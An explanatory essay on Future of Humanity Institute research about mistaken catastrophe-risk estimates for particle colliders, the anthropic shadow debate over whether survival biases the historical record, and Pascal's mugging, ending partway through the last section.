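# The Future of Humanity Institute on unlikely catastrophes, anthropic reasoning and moral uncertainty

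## The chance that a risk estimate is itself mistaken

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Much of FHI's work concerned small chances of very large outcomes and used a few ideas from probability theory. A *credence* is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A *conditional probability*, written P(X|A), is the probability of X supposing that A is true. The chance of drawing a king from a pack of cards is 1 in 13, but it is 1 in 3 if the card is a face card. *Bayes's rule*, P(A|X) = P(X|A)P(A)/P(X), converts P(X|A) into P(A|X). If 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive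 for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths is an expected loss of five lives.

Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live then. Their calculations therefore multiply very large stakes by small and poorly known probabilities. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) gave a crude example in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each living a hundred years, for the billion years the Earth has left, there will be 10¹⁷ lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is an expected loss of a hundred million lives, and a one-in-a-million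 chance is an expected loss of a hundred billion. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on whether a published estimate of "one in a billion" should be believed.

### From the reported probability to the real one

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, all then at FHI, argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that nobody should take an estimate of a catastrophe's probability at face value. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010. They first point out that an expert who calculates such a probability assumes that the calculation, and everything underneath it, is sound. Call the catastrophe X, and let A be the claim that the argument is sound. The expert supplies P(X|A), but a person deciding what to do needs P(X).

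To get from one to the other, split up the ways in which X can happen. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and the argument is unsound. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) is P(X|A) times P(A), and the other term splits in the same way:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

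Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, so they allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, slightly under one in a billion, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. This calculation follows from the law of total probability, so any dispute has to be about the numbers put into it. By Bayes's rule, if the catastrophe did happen, the chance that the argument had been flawed would be about 99.9%.

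A claim that X is outright impossible fares no better. It sets P(X|A) to zero and leaves the second term where it was.

Most risk estimates don't need this correction. If the reported risk is 10%, the correction might move it only to 10.001%. The stakes also have to be high for the correction to matter. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about, but the same increase in the chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of a thousand lives.

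Doubt about the report's argument usually raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the true risk has very little room to be lower and a great deal of room to be higher. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt can move ordinary estimates in either direction. P(X) is higher than P(X|A) whenever P(X|not-A) is higher than P(X|A). To deny that P(X|not-A) is higher, a person needs grounds for thinking X rarer than one in a billion that would hold even if the report's argument failed. People sometimes do have such grounds, which causes a problem later. When the reported probability is close to 1, doubt lowers the estimate instead.

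### How arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues break it into three parts. The *theory* is the general background, such as Newtonian mechanics. The *model* applies the theory to the case: for an asteroid, its position, speed and mass, along with choices such as whether to include the other planets. The *calculation* works out what follows from the model. Risk analysts more often separate model uncertainty from parameter uncertainty (doubt about the values of particular quantities), but that division has no place for a slip in the arithmetic or for a false background theory. Theory and model need only be *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand; Newton will do for asteroids and will not do for electron orbitals. If arithmetic mistakes happen equally often whether or not the physics is right, then

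P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

With 99.9% for each, P(A) is about 99.7%, and the chance of a flaw is already three in a thousand.

Experts have made serious mistakes in theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. Ord and colleagues count this as a failure of theory because nobody yet knew of radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat. A physicist who left it out today would have a bad model. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954, the theory was sound, but the model neglected the role of the isotope lithium-7. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, an account of a talk by Ord, explains that lithium-7 breaks down into tritium under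 fast neutrons and boosts the production of neutrons. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because a piece of Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones.

Anecdotes like these don't give an error rate. For calculations, Ord and colleagues start with hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of administrations even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts probably do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, so Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. For whole arguments, they use retraction rates. A 2007 study of the biomedical database MEDLINE found a raw rate of 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers. Its statistical model implied a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as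 closely as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because journals don't retract papers for unnoticed flaws. They also concede that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied fields.

More recent evidence makes one in a thousand look optimistic for ordinary papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on the language model GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers, looking only for objective errors such as broken derivations and miscalculations. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one potentially substantive mistake, the kind that could change some results or mislead a reader about them. Human experts reviewed 316 of the flagged errors and confirmed 263. The checker caught only 60% of the errors that the researchers had planted as a test. However,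 a paper's main conclusion can still be right when one of its formulas is wrong, and few conference papers get as much attention as a report on the end of the world. A third would be an unreasonably high value for P(not-A) in a collider safety report, but a value far below one in a thousand would also need some justification.

### The colliders

*Probing the Improbable* uses particle physics as its test case. In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York state, might produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet might absorb atomic nuclei one after another until it had consumed the planet. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used evidence from natural collisions to put an upper limit on the risk. Cosmic rays have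 struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. But a strangelet from such a collision would fly off at nearly the speed of light and very probably break up, whereas a collider might make one almost at rest. So Dar and colleagues looked at the rarer case of two cosmic rays meeting head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars, and would later destroy the stars in something like a supernova. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often. This puts the chance of disaster below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or, with 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, less than 2 in a billion per year of running.

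Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that chain. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. For possible errors to add less risk than the bound, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under about 1 in 1.5 million. That is less implausible than it sounds, because Dar and colleagues assumed the worst case at many steps, and many possible errors would only reduce the safety margin.

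The way physicists handled these numbers is perhaps the better evidence of fallibility. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that over that period, their bound of 2 in a billion per year is compatible with probably destroying the Earth. Over the planned ten years, the bound allows a 2 in 100 million chance of destruction, or 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people, though he stressed that this was an upper limit and that the true risk might well be zero. The first draft of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* went further and described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error; they dropped the phrase after Kent complained. When RHIC had been running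 for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument also failed to account for the fact that only surviving planets have observers. Kent had anticipated the general problem of mistaken risk estimates in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), in which he called even a one-in-a-million probability of error alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude global catastrophe.

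The worry about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, was that it might create microscopic black holes. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the risk that someone might accept. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster can be at most 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The risk from a flawed safety argument must itself fall within that limit. If the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴, which is 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a chance that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the last word. The limit of 1,000 deaths is illustrative and lenient. Kent guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than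 about ten certain deaths from RHIC, and a limit of ten would lower the threshold to 0.0015%.

By then, CERN's case for safety had changed more than once, as the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it.

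The argument that followed was much better built. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, stacked three layers:

1. Black holes this small should evaporate almost instantly, a result that theorists reach by several routes.
2. Suppose they don't evaporate. Most would start out with an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth, so nature would already have run the experiment. For the LHC to be a new danger, black holes would have to shed their charge without evaporating, and both processes depend on the same sort of quantum effect.
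3. Suppose stable, neutral black holes exist anyway. How fast they grow depends on the distance at which gravity passes from a higher-dimensional form to the familiar one. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms, the Earth would reach its natural end before a black hole grew large enough to matter. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have eaten white dwarf stars that astronomers can see and know to be more than a billion years old. The ranges overlap, so no distance is left uncovered.

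Disaster now requires every layer to fail. The error term contains the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, times the chance that the third fails given that both have. If the failures are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the product is one in a billion. In *It is hard not to write satire*, Sandberg (2008) did the same calculation for a less credible fear, that the LHC's liquid helium might explode. He counted about seven independent arguments against it. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are wrong is 10⁻²¹.

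Those figures depend largely on the assumption that the layers fail independently. If physicists turned out to be wrong about evaporation, their understanding of quantum black holes would be flawed, and their claim that evaporation and discharge go together would be less credible too. If each later layer has a 1 in 10 chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the product is 1 in 100,000. The third layer is the most nearly independent, since it uses well-tested physics at large distances and the ages of real stars, though Kent had warned about RHIC that empirical bounds also carry theoretical assumptions. For risk assessments in general, Ord and colleagues recommend a similar approach: independent replication, separate models of the same risk, and a "red team" whose job is to show that the danger is real. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders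 of magnitude.

### The number nobody has

Ord presented the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. According to Reason, Mangano objected furiously that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error could be applied "to everything". Ord answered that the analysis was meant only for experiments that pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. But someone still has to decide which experiments pose such a risk and which, like dropping a pencil, do not.

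Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying anything, so it seems just as likely that the world would end because someone did *not* drop it, and the expected losses cancel. Readers of Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post about the paper, had fun with this. One proposed the "pencilet": matter's true ground state is a pencil, and a hard enough drop will convert the universe. Give physicists a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong to scoff, and pencilets a 1 in 10 chance of being real if they are wrong, and you have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing six billion people. (The commenter put the expected deaths in the millions. They come to 60,000, a calculation error of just the sort the paper describes.)

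The parody works because the 1 in 10 figure has no basis. Another commenter observed that a flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. For example, if 1 in 10,000 papers is wrong, publishing a paper which says that no pink unicorn will impale you does not give you a 1 in 10,000 chance of impalement. Your credence stays roughly what it was without the paper. This seems the right way to read P(X|not-A), and it means that the argument limits how much a proof of safety can reassure a reader. A single argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed cannot lower a reader's credence in disaster by much more than a factor of a thousand. How worried the reader should be afterwards depends on their initial credence.

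For black holes at the LHC, nobody has an agreed starting point. Here is what the original example looks like with the report's one in a billion and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw held fixed:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | about 6,500 |
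| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion | about 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

In a correction to its article, Reason gave Ord's overall estimate for the LHC as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which covers the top two rows. Mangano's would presumably have been below the bottom row. Sandberg suggested ranking scares by how coherent they are and whether they fit physical theories that haven't been ruled out, which puts black holes far above killer tomatoes. This ranking doesn't give any of the scenarios a probability, and he admitted that the set of barely possible risks is so large and fuzzy that we have no rational way of telling which to ignore.

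Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and that people should take reports at face value. The combined estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. A critic would have to be about 99.9% sure that the method is wrong to bring the estimate down to twice the report's figure. This is a good reply to doubts about the method, but it doesn't address doubts about P(X|not-A), because the 10⁻⁶ already depends on a guess at that quantity.

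*Probing the Improbable* concedes that we have very little idea what value to use. One defence is that decision-makers are always in this position. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, argues that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. This is a good reason not to drop the error term, but it does not narrow the range from 13 to 650,000 expected deaths, and most decisions about whether to switch on a machine would change somewhere within that range.

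Some recent work on AI estimates the other half of the error term, the chance that the argument fails. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) estimates a probability for each of its "defeaters", the specific ways in which the argument might fail. In a sample case about cyber misuse, it rates all but one of the defeaters as highly likely, though further work on the case would remove many of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that, without a stated time horizon and stated assumptions, the apparent precision of a single figure for the probability of extinction can hide large differences between assessments.

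Johnson argued that judges should not rely on a numerical estimate of the risk. In his talk at the 2008 conference, Mangano had mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. Johnson compared this with the error rates that Ord and colleagues had collected, roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and concluded that the upper limit on the risk depends almost entirely on the chance that the assessment is flawed. He granted that a flawed assessment would not make the collider dangerous. But since a court cannot measure the chance of a flaw or the danger from the collider, he proposed that it consider things it can judge, such as how long and intricate the safety argument is and whether its writers' careers depend on the answer. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety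 came from CERN's Theory Division.

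## Whether our survival hides past catastrophes

The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders relies on the record of the past. Estimates of the risk from asteroids and volcanoes do too: geologists count craters and ash layers and divide by the time covered. Several people at FHI thought this method could mislead, because a catastrophe that killed everyone on a planet would leave nobody there to record it.

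Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* opens with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. You catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. This is no evidence against smaller fish if your net can't catch them. An *observation selection effect* is a similar limit on evidence, but it arises because someone must exist to collect the evidence. For example, we were going to find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however rarely that happens. Bostrom concludes that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth can't show whether such life is common, provided that it was bound to evolve somewhere.

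Philosophers have proposed two rules for reasoning about such cases, and a person can accept either, both or neither. The *self-sampling assumption* is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your *reference class*, the group you count yourself in. The *self-indication assumption* is that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

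### The toy model

The term "anthropic shadow" comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade and Sandberg and Bostrom of FHI. The shadow is the range of past catastrophes that no one could observe because they would have prevented observers from existing. The term also refers to the bias that this is said to cause.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in some stretch of the past. It happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. There are three possible histories: no catastrophe (probability 1 − P), a catastrophe that people survive (PQ), and a catastrophe that kills everyone (the rest). Anyone alive now must be in one of the first two, so by Bayes's rule the probability that they find the catastrophe in their past is

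PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the numerator is 0.05 and the denominator is 0.55, which gives 1/11. The catastrophe strikes half of all such planets, but only one in eleven of the planets that still have people. Ćirković and colleagues divide the true probability by this figure to get an "overconfidence" ratio, here 0.5 ÷ (1/11) = 5.5. If Q falls to 0.01, the ratio rises to 50.5, and it approaches infinity as Q approaches 0. They conclude that we should have no confidence in the historical record as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

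They expect the bias to affect hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors, are still uncertain, and that scientists know mainly from traces on Earth. Their list includes asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and very strong solar flares. The bias should be weaker for stellar explosions, because astronomers can also count those in other galaxies.

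Ćirković and colleagues plotted known impact craters by size and age. Very large recent craters are missing, and the only clear outlier is Chicxulub, at 65 million years old. They point out that we could never find traces of a 100-kilometre object that hit within the last half a billion years, so the lack of such traces doesn't show that these impacts are rare. The gap isn't much evidence for an anthropic shadow either, because if giant impacts are simply rare, a short recent period will usually contain none. Ćirković and colleagues also grant that telescope searches for asteroids now matter more than craters for estimating the danger.

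They apply the same reasoning to a 1983 argument by the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees about *vacuum decay*, in which a high-energy collision shifts empty space into a lower-energy state and starts a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light. Hut and Rees argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays collide at much higher energies than any accelerator can reach, and the Earth and Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of them. But nobody survives vacuum decay, so Q = 0, and anyone who checks will find the Earth and Moon intact. Ćirković and colleagues therefore think the argument should not reassure us, and they find the same error in CERN's 2008 safety report on the Large Hadron Collider.

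### Two attempts to avoid the bias

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence unaffected by the anthropic shadow. For strangelets and black holes, they used objects whose destruction we would have survived. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as its light, so nobody could see another place destroyed.

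Tegmark and Bostrom solved this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose vacuum decay destroys a region of space once every τ years on average, so that the region is still intact at time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few regions last long enough for planets to form late, and most observers live on planets that formed early. If τ is 2.5 billion years, a region is about seven times as likely to be intact 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang as at 9.1 billion years, when the Earth formed. They combined this with an estimate of when habitable planets form, and found that if τ were 2.5 billion years, an observer would have only a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. The chance falls to 1% if τ is 1.6 billion years and 0.1% if it is 1.1 billion. They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

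Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the method works only for catastrophes that can also stop a planet from forming. Asteroids can't destroy a planet before it exists, so a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive its first few billion years, and its formation date is no evidence about the rate of impacts. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's formation date as evidence about vacuum decay.

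*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the risk from all natural causes together. If the chance of extinction is μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat higher risks as almost certainly excluded. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance is about 10%, and they consider the true risk likely to be lower. If they count the two million years of the genus *Homo*, the 1 in 87,000 figure becomes 1 in 870,000. These bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so they don't cover nuclear war.

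They then tested for a selection effect. Perhaps a species needs a long time to become able to study its own past, so any species that can do so will find a long record. If the ability arrives at random, the upper bounds stay within a factor of two of the originals, even if it would typically take billions of years to arrive. This is because where extinction is frequent, the few species that develop the ability do so quickly. Suppose extinction typically comes after a thousand years and the ability after a million. The species that develop the ability before dying out will take only about a thousand years on average, so they will find a short record, unlike ours.

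The exception is an ability that takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If it always takes 200,000 years, then every species that can ask the question has lasted at least that long, and this method lets us learn almost nothing from our record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing doesn't look fixed. They also looked for signs that our survival was a fluke. The best candidate for a narrow escape is the eruption of the supervolcano Toba 74,000 years ago, but people in South Africa thrived through it, and most species of great ape show no population crash at that time.

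### Jack and Jill

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there was no bias to correct. Thomas starts from the principle that what you should believe depends on the evidence you have. It doesn't matter in itself whether you could have had different evidence.

In the original fishing example, the size of the net's holes did not depend on the fish. Suppose instead that someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it. The large holes would then be evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. Thomas thinks our survival is like the holes in the designed net, because how long life lasts depends on how often catastrophes happen.

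His main argument compares two people. A supervolcano erupts before each generation on Earth with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who belongs to the nth generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P from the geological record. Jill lives at the same time on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the same record. A fatal eruption on Earth would have prevented Jack from existing, but Jill would still have been there to observe it. The shadow should therefore not bias her estimate, even if it biases Jack's.

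But they can share almost all their evidence. Both can know the number of eruptions, that none was fatal, and that Jack and Jill both exist. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". Given the evidence they share, each is equally likely to be Jack or Jill whatever P is, so learning which one they are can't be evidence about P. Jack should therefore accept Jill's estimate, and Jill has no reason to correct for a shadow.

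Thomas explains what went wrong in the earlier work with three claims:

- Long survival is evidence that dangerous events are rare.
- Given that life has survived, the observed frequency of these events is evidence for a true rate higher than that frequency.
- The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a rate close to the observed one.

Suppose Q = 0.1 and Jack finds one eruption in the past 11 periods. Life survives each period with probability 1 − P + PQ, which is 0.55 if P is 1/2 and about 0.918 if P is 1/11, the observed frequency. Its probability of surviving all 11 periods is the per-period probability raised to the 11th power.

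| What happens | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. If P is 1/2, survivors will find an eruption in only about one period in eleven. But there will very rarely be any survivors, and the first row outweighs the second.

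The probability of one eruption in 11 periods, followed by survival, is 11 × P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × Q. Q is the same for both values of P, so it cancels and has no effect on the final result. Once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none was fatal. The ratio of 5.5 is correct in the sense that someone who already knows that P is 1/2 should expect survivors to find a frequency of 1/11, but someone who finds a frequency of 1/11 shouldn't conclude that P is 1/2.

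The 2010 paper contains the same mathematics. In its general model, a disaster can happen on each of N occasions with probability α, and each disaster kills everyone with probability β. The chance of surviving with k disasters in the record is proportional to αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ(1 − β)ᵏ. The lethality β appears only in the last factor, which doesn't contain α. With the uniform prior that Ćirković and colleagues use, their formula therefore gives the same estimate of α however lethal the disasters are.

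When Q is 0, Jack will find no eruptions. Thomas compares him with someone who has seen a coin land tails a thousand times in a row. Jack should be confident that the chance of an eruption is close to zero, just as the other person should be about the chance of heads. An estimate of zero is probably slightly too low, but only because the true chance can't be below zero.

Thomas finds the same omission in the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans lasted long enough to study their past, but this survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Including that evidence restores their original bounds, even if the ability to study the past takes a fixed time to develop. For vacuum decay, Thomas uses the fact that our region has lasted 13.7 billion years. At the 95% level, this gives a τ of at least about 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's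 2.5 billion. In both cases, the dispute changes the published bounds by no more than about a factor of two, but it matters far more for a hazard that is nearly always fatal and that we know only from our own planet's past.

### What defenders can still contest

Thomas relies on the premise that if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should match. This seems obvious for an ordinary coin toss, but it is hard to apply consistently when the event affects how many people exist. Suppose a coin toss results in a world of 10 people if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails, and Jacob has forgotten who he is. The chance that he turns out to be Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so learning his name favours heads by ten to one. His credence can match the chance of heads before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both.

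Thomas thinks our credence should match the chance after we learn who we are, since that is the normal situation, and accepts whatever credences this implies for someone with no idea who they are. Someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption but not the self-indication assumption will usually have the two match before. This leads to the *doomsday argument*, that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think, because learning our place in history favours a small total population. The self-indication assumption favours the world with the larger population by just enough to cancel this shift. But the doomsday argument applies to Jill as much as to Jack, so it can't be what Ćirković and colleagues had in mind.

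A defender of the shadow needs a reason to ignore the first row of the table. They could say that nobody should ever be surprised to exist. Toby Crisford, who found the same cancellation as Thomas in an earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, answers with a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play again. If survival were no evidence about which gun you had picked, switching guns would not change your odds. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, and one who plans to switch about 1 in 1,000.

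A more promising defence assumes a universe with so many inhabited planets that some people will reach the eleventh period whatever P is. Bostrom's remark about intelligent life would then seem to apply, since we were always going to find ourselves on one of the planets that survived. He notes that some philosophers reject this reasoning because our evidence is about this planet in particular, and a low P makes this planet more likely to survive.

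Even on Bostrom's side of that question, the result depends on the reference class. Suppose there are very many planets with the same P, each with a constant population until a fatal eruption. Under self-sampling alone, if the class contains observers from every period, about 1 in 900 of them live in the eleventh period when P is 1/2, and about 1 in 29 when P is 1/11. Living so late is still evidence for a low rate, much as the Earth's late formation was for Tegmark and Bostrom. It favours 1/11 by about 31 to 1, which the single eruption reduces to about 8 to 1. Survival stops counting as evidence only if the class is limited to observers in the eleventh period, and the odds are then 3.9 to 1 in favour of 1/2. Crisford argues that this choice is arbitrary, and that it is hard even to say which aliens live at the "same" point in history as us. If the defender also accepts self-indication,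 the result returns to 72 to 1 for 1/11 with either class.

Recent work on anthropic reasoning gives the defender limited help. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock 2025) argues that the standard puzzles work equally well with coloured balls in place of people, and that the difficulty is not knowing how the sample was drawn. This supports Thomas's view that Jack's problem is an ordinary one about chances. But Burock also points out that if someone was going to show you a wolf whatever the size of the pack, seeing a wolf is no evidence about the size. The defender has to say that our survival is likewise no evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because we were going to observe it whatever the risk.

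Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the probability that a particular observer exists by the probability of selecting that observer from the reference class. They agree with Bostrom that we can learn little from our existence alone about how common life is, except that it can't be so rare that nobody would exist. They also keep the doomsday argument's penalty on large populations. In the example with many planets, their method gives the 8 to 1 result if the class includes every period. They argue that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as it is wide enough for the question, and that a narrower class gives wrong answers. How often eruptions end life is a question about planets at every age, so a class containing only our contemporaries looks too narrow.

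## Pascal's mugging and tiny probabilities of vast value

The first two arguments concern how likely a catastrophe is. Expected value raises a further difficulty even when everyone agrees on the probability. If a large enough payoff can make up for any probability, however small, a person who maximises expected value will sometimes give up a real benefit for a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing.

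The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers tall. A fourth arrow makes the number incomparably larger. Yudkowsky was thinking of formal versions of Occam's razor, which treat a hypothesis as less probable if it takes a longer computer program to describe. A short program can describe a gigantic number, so the stakes in a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. He worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override everything else. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of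 rationality than pay, but he had no solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the problem into a three-page dialogue. The victim is Blaise Pascal, whose wager was that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Many philosophers blame the wager's odd results on infinity. That explanation doesn't apply to Bostrom's case, because the mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite", as Yudkowsky's number was too. The mugger has also forgotten his gun, so he offers a reward instead of making a threat.

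His first offers fail. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mugger would keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal replies that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magic that can produce any finite quantity of happy life. Before naming a quantity, he asks how likely it is that he has this magic and will use it to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days in return. The expected gain is

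10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. The dialogue ends there, without stating a moral.

### Ways to keep the wallet

Pascal hands over his wallet because of four features of his reasoning. He thinks value adds up without limit, so that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. He is not averse to risk and does not discount the future. His credence in the mugger's promise does not fall as fast as the promised reward grows. He thinks he should do whatever has the highest expected value.

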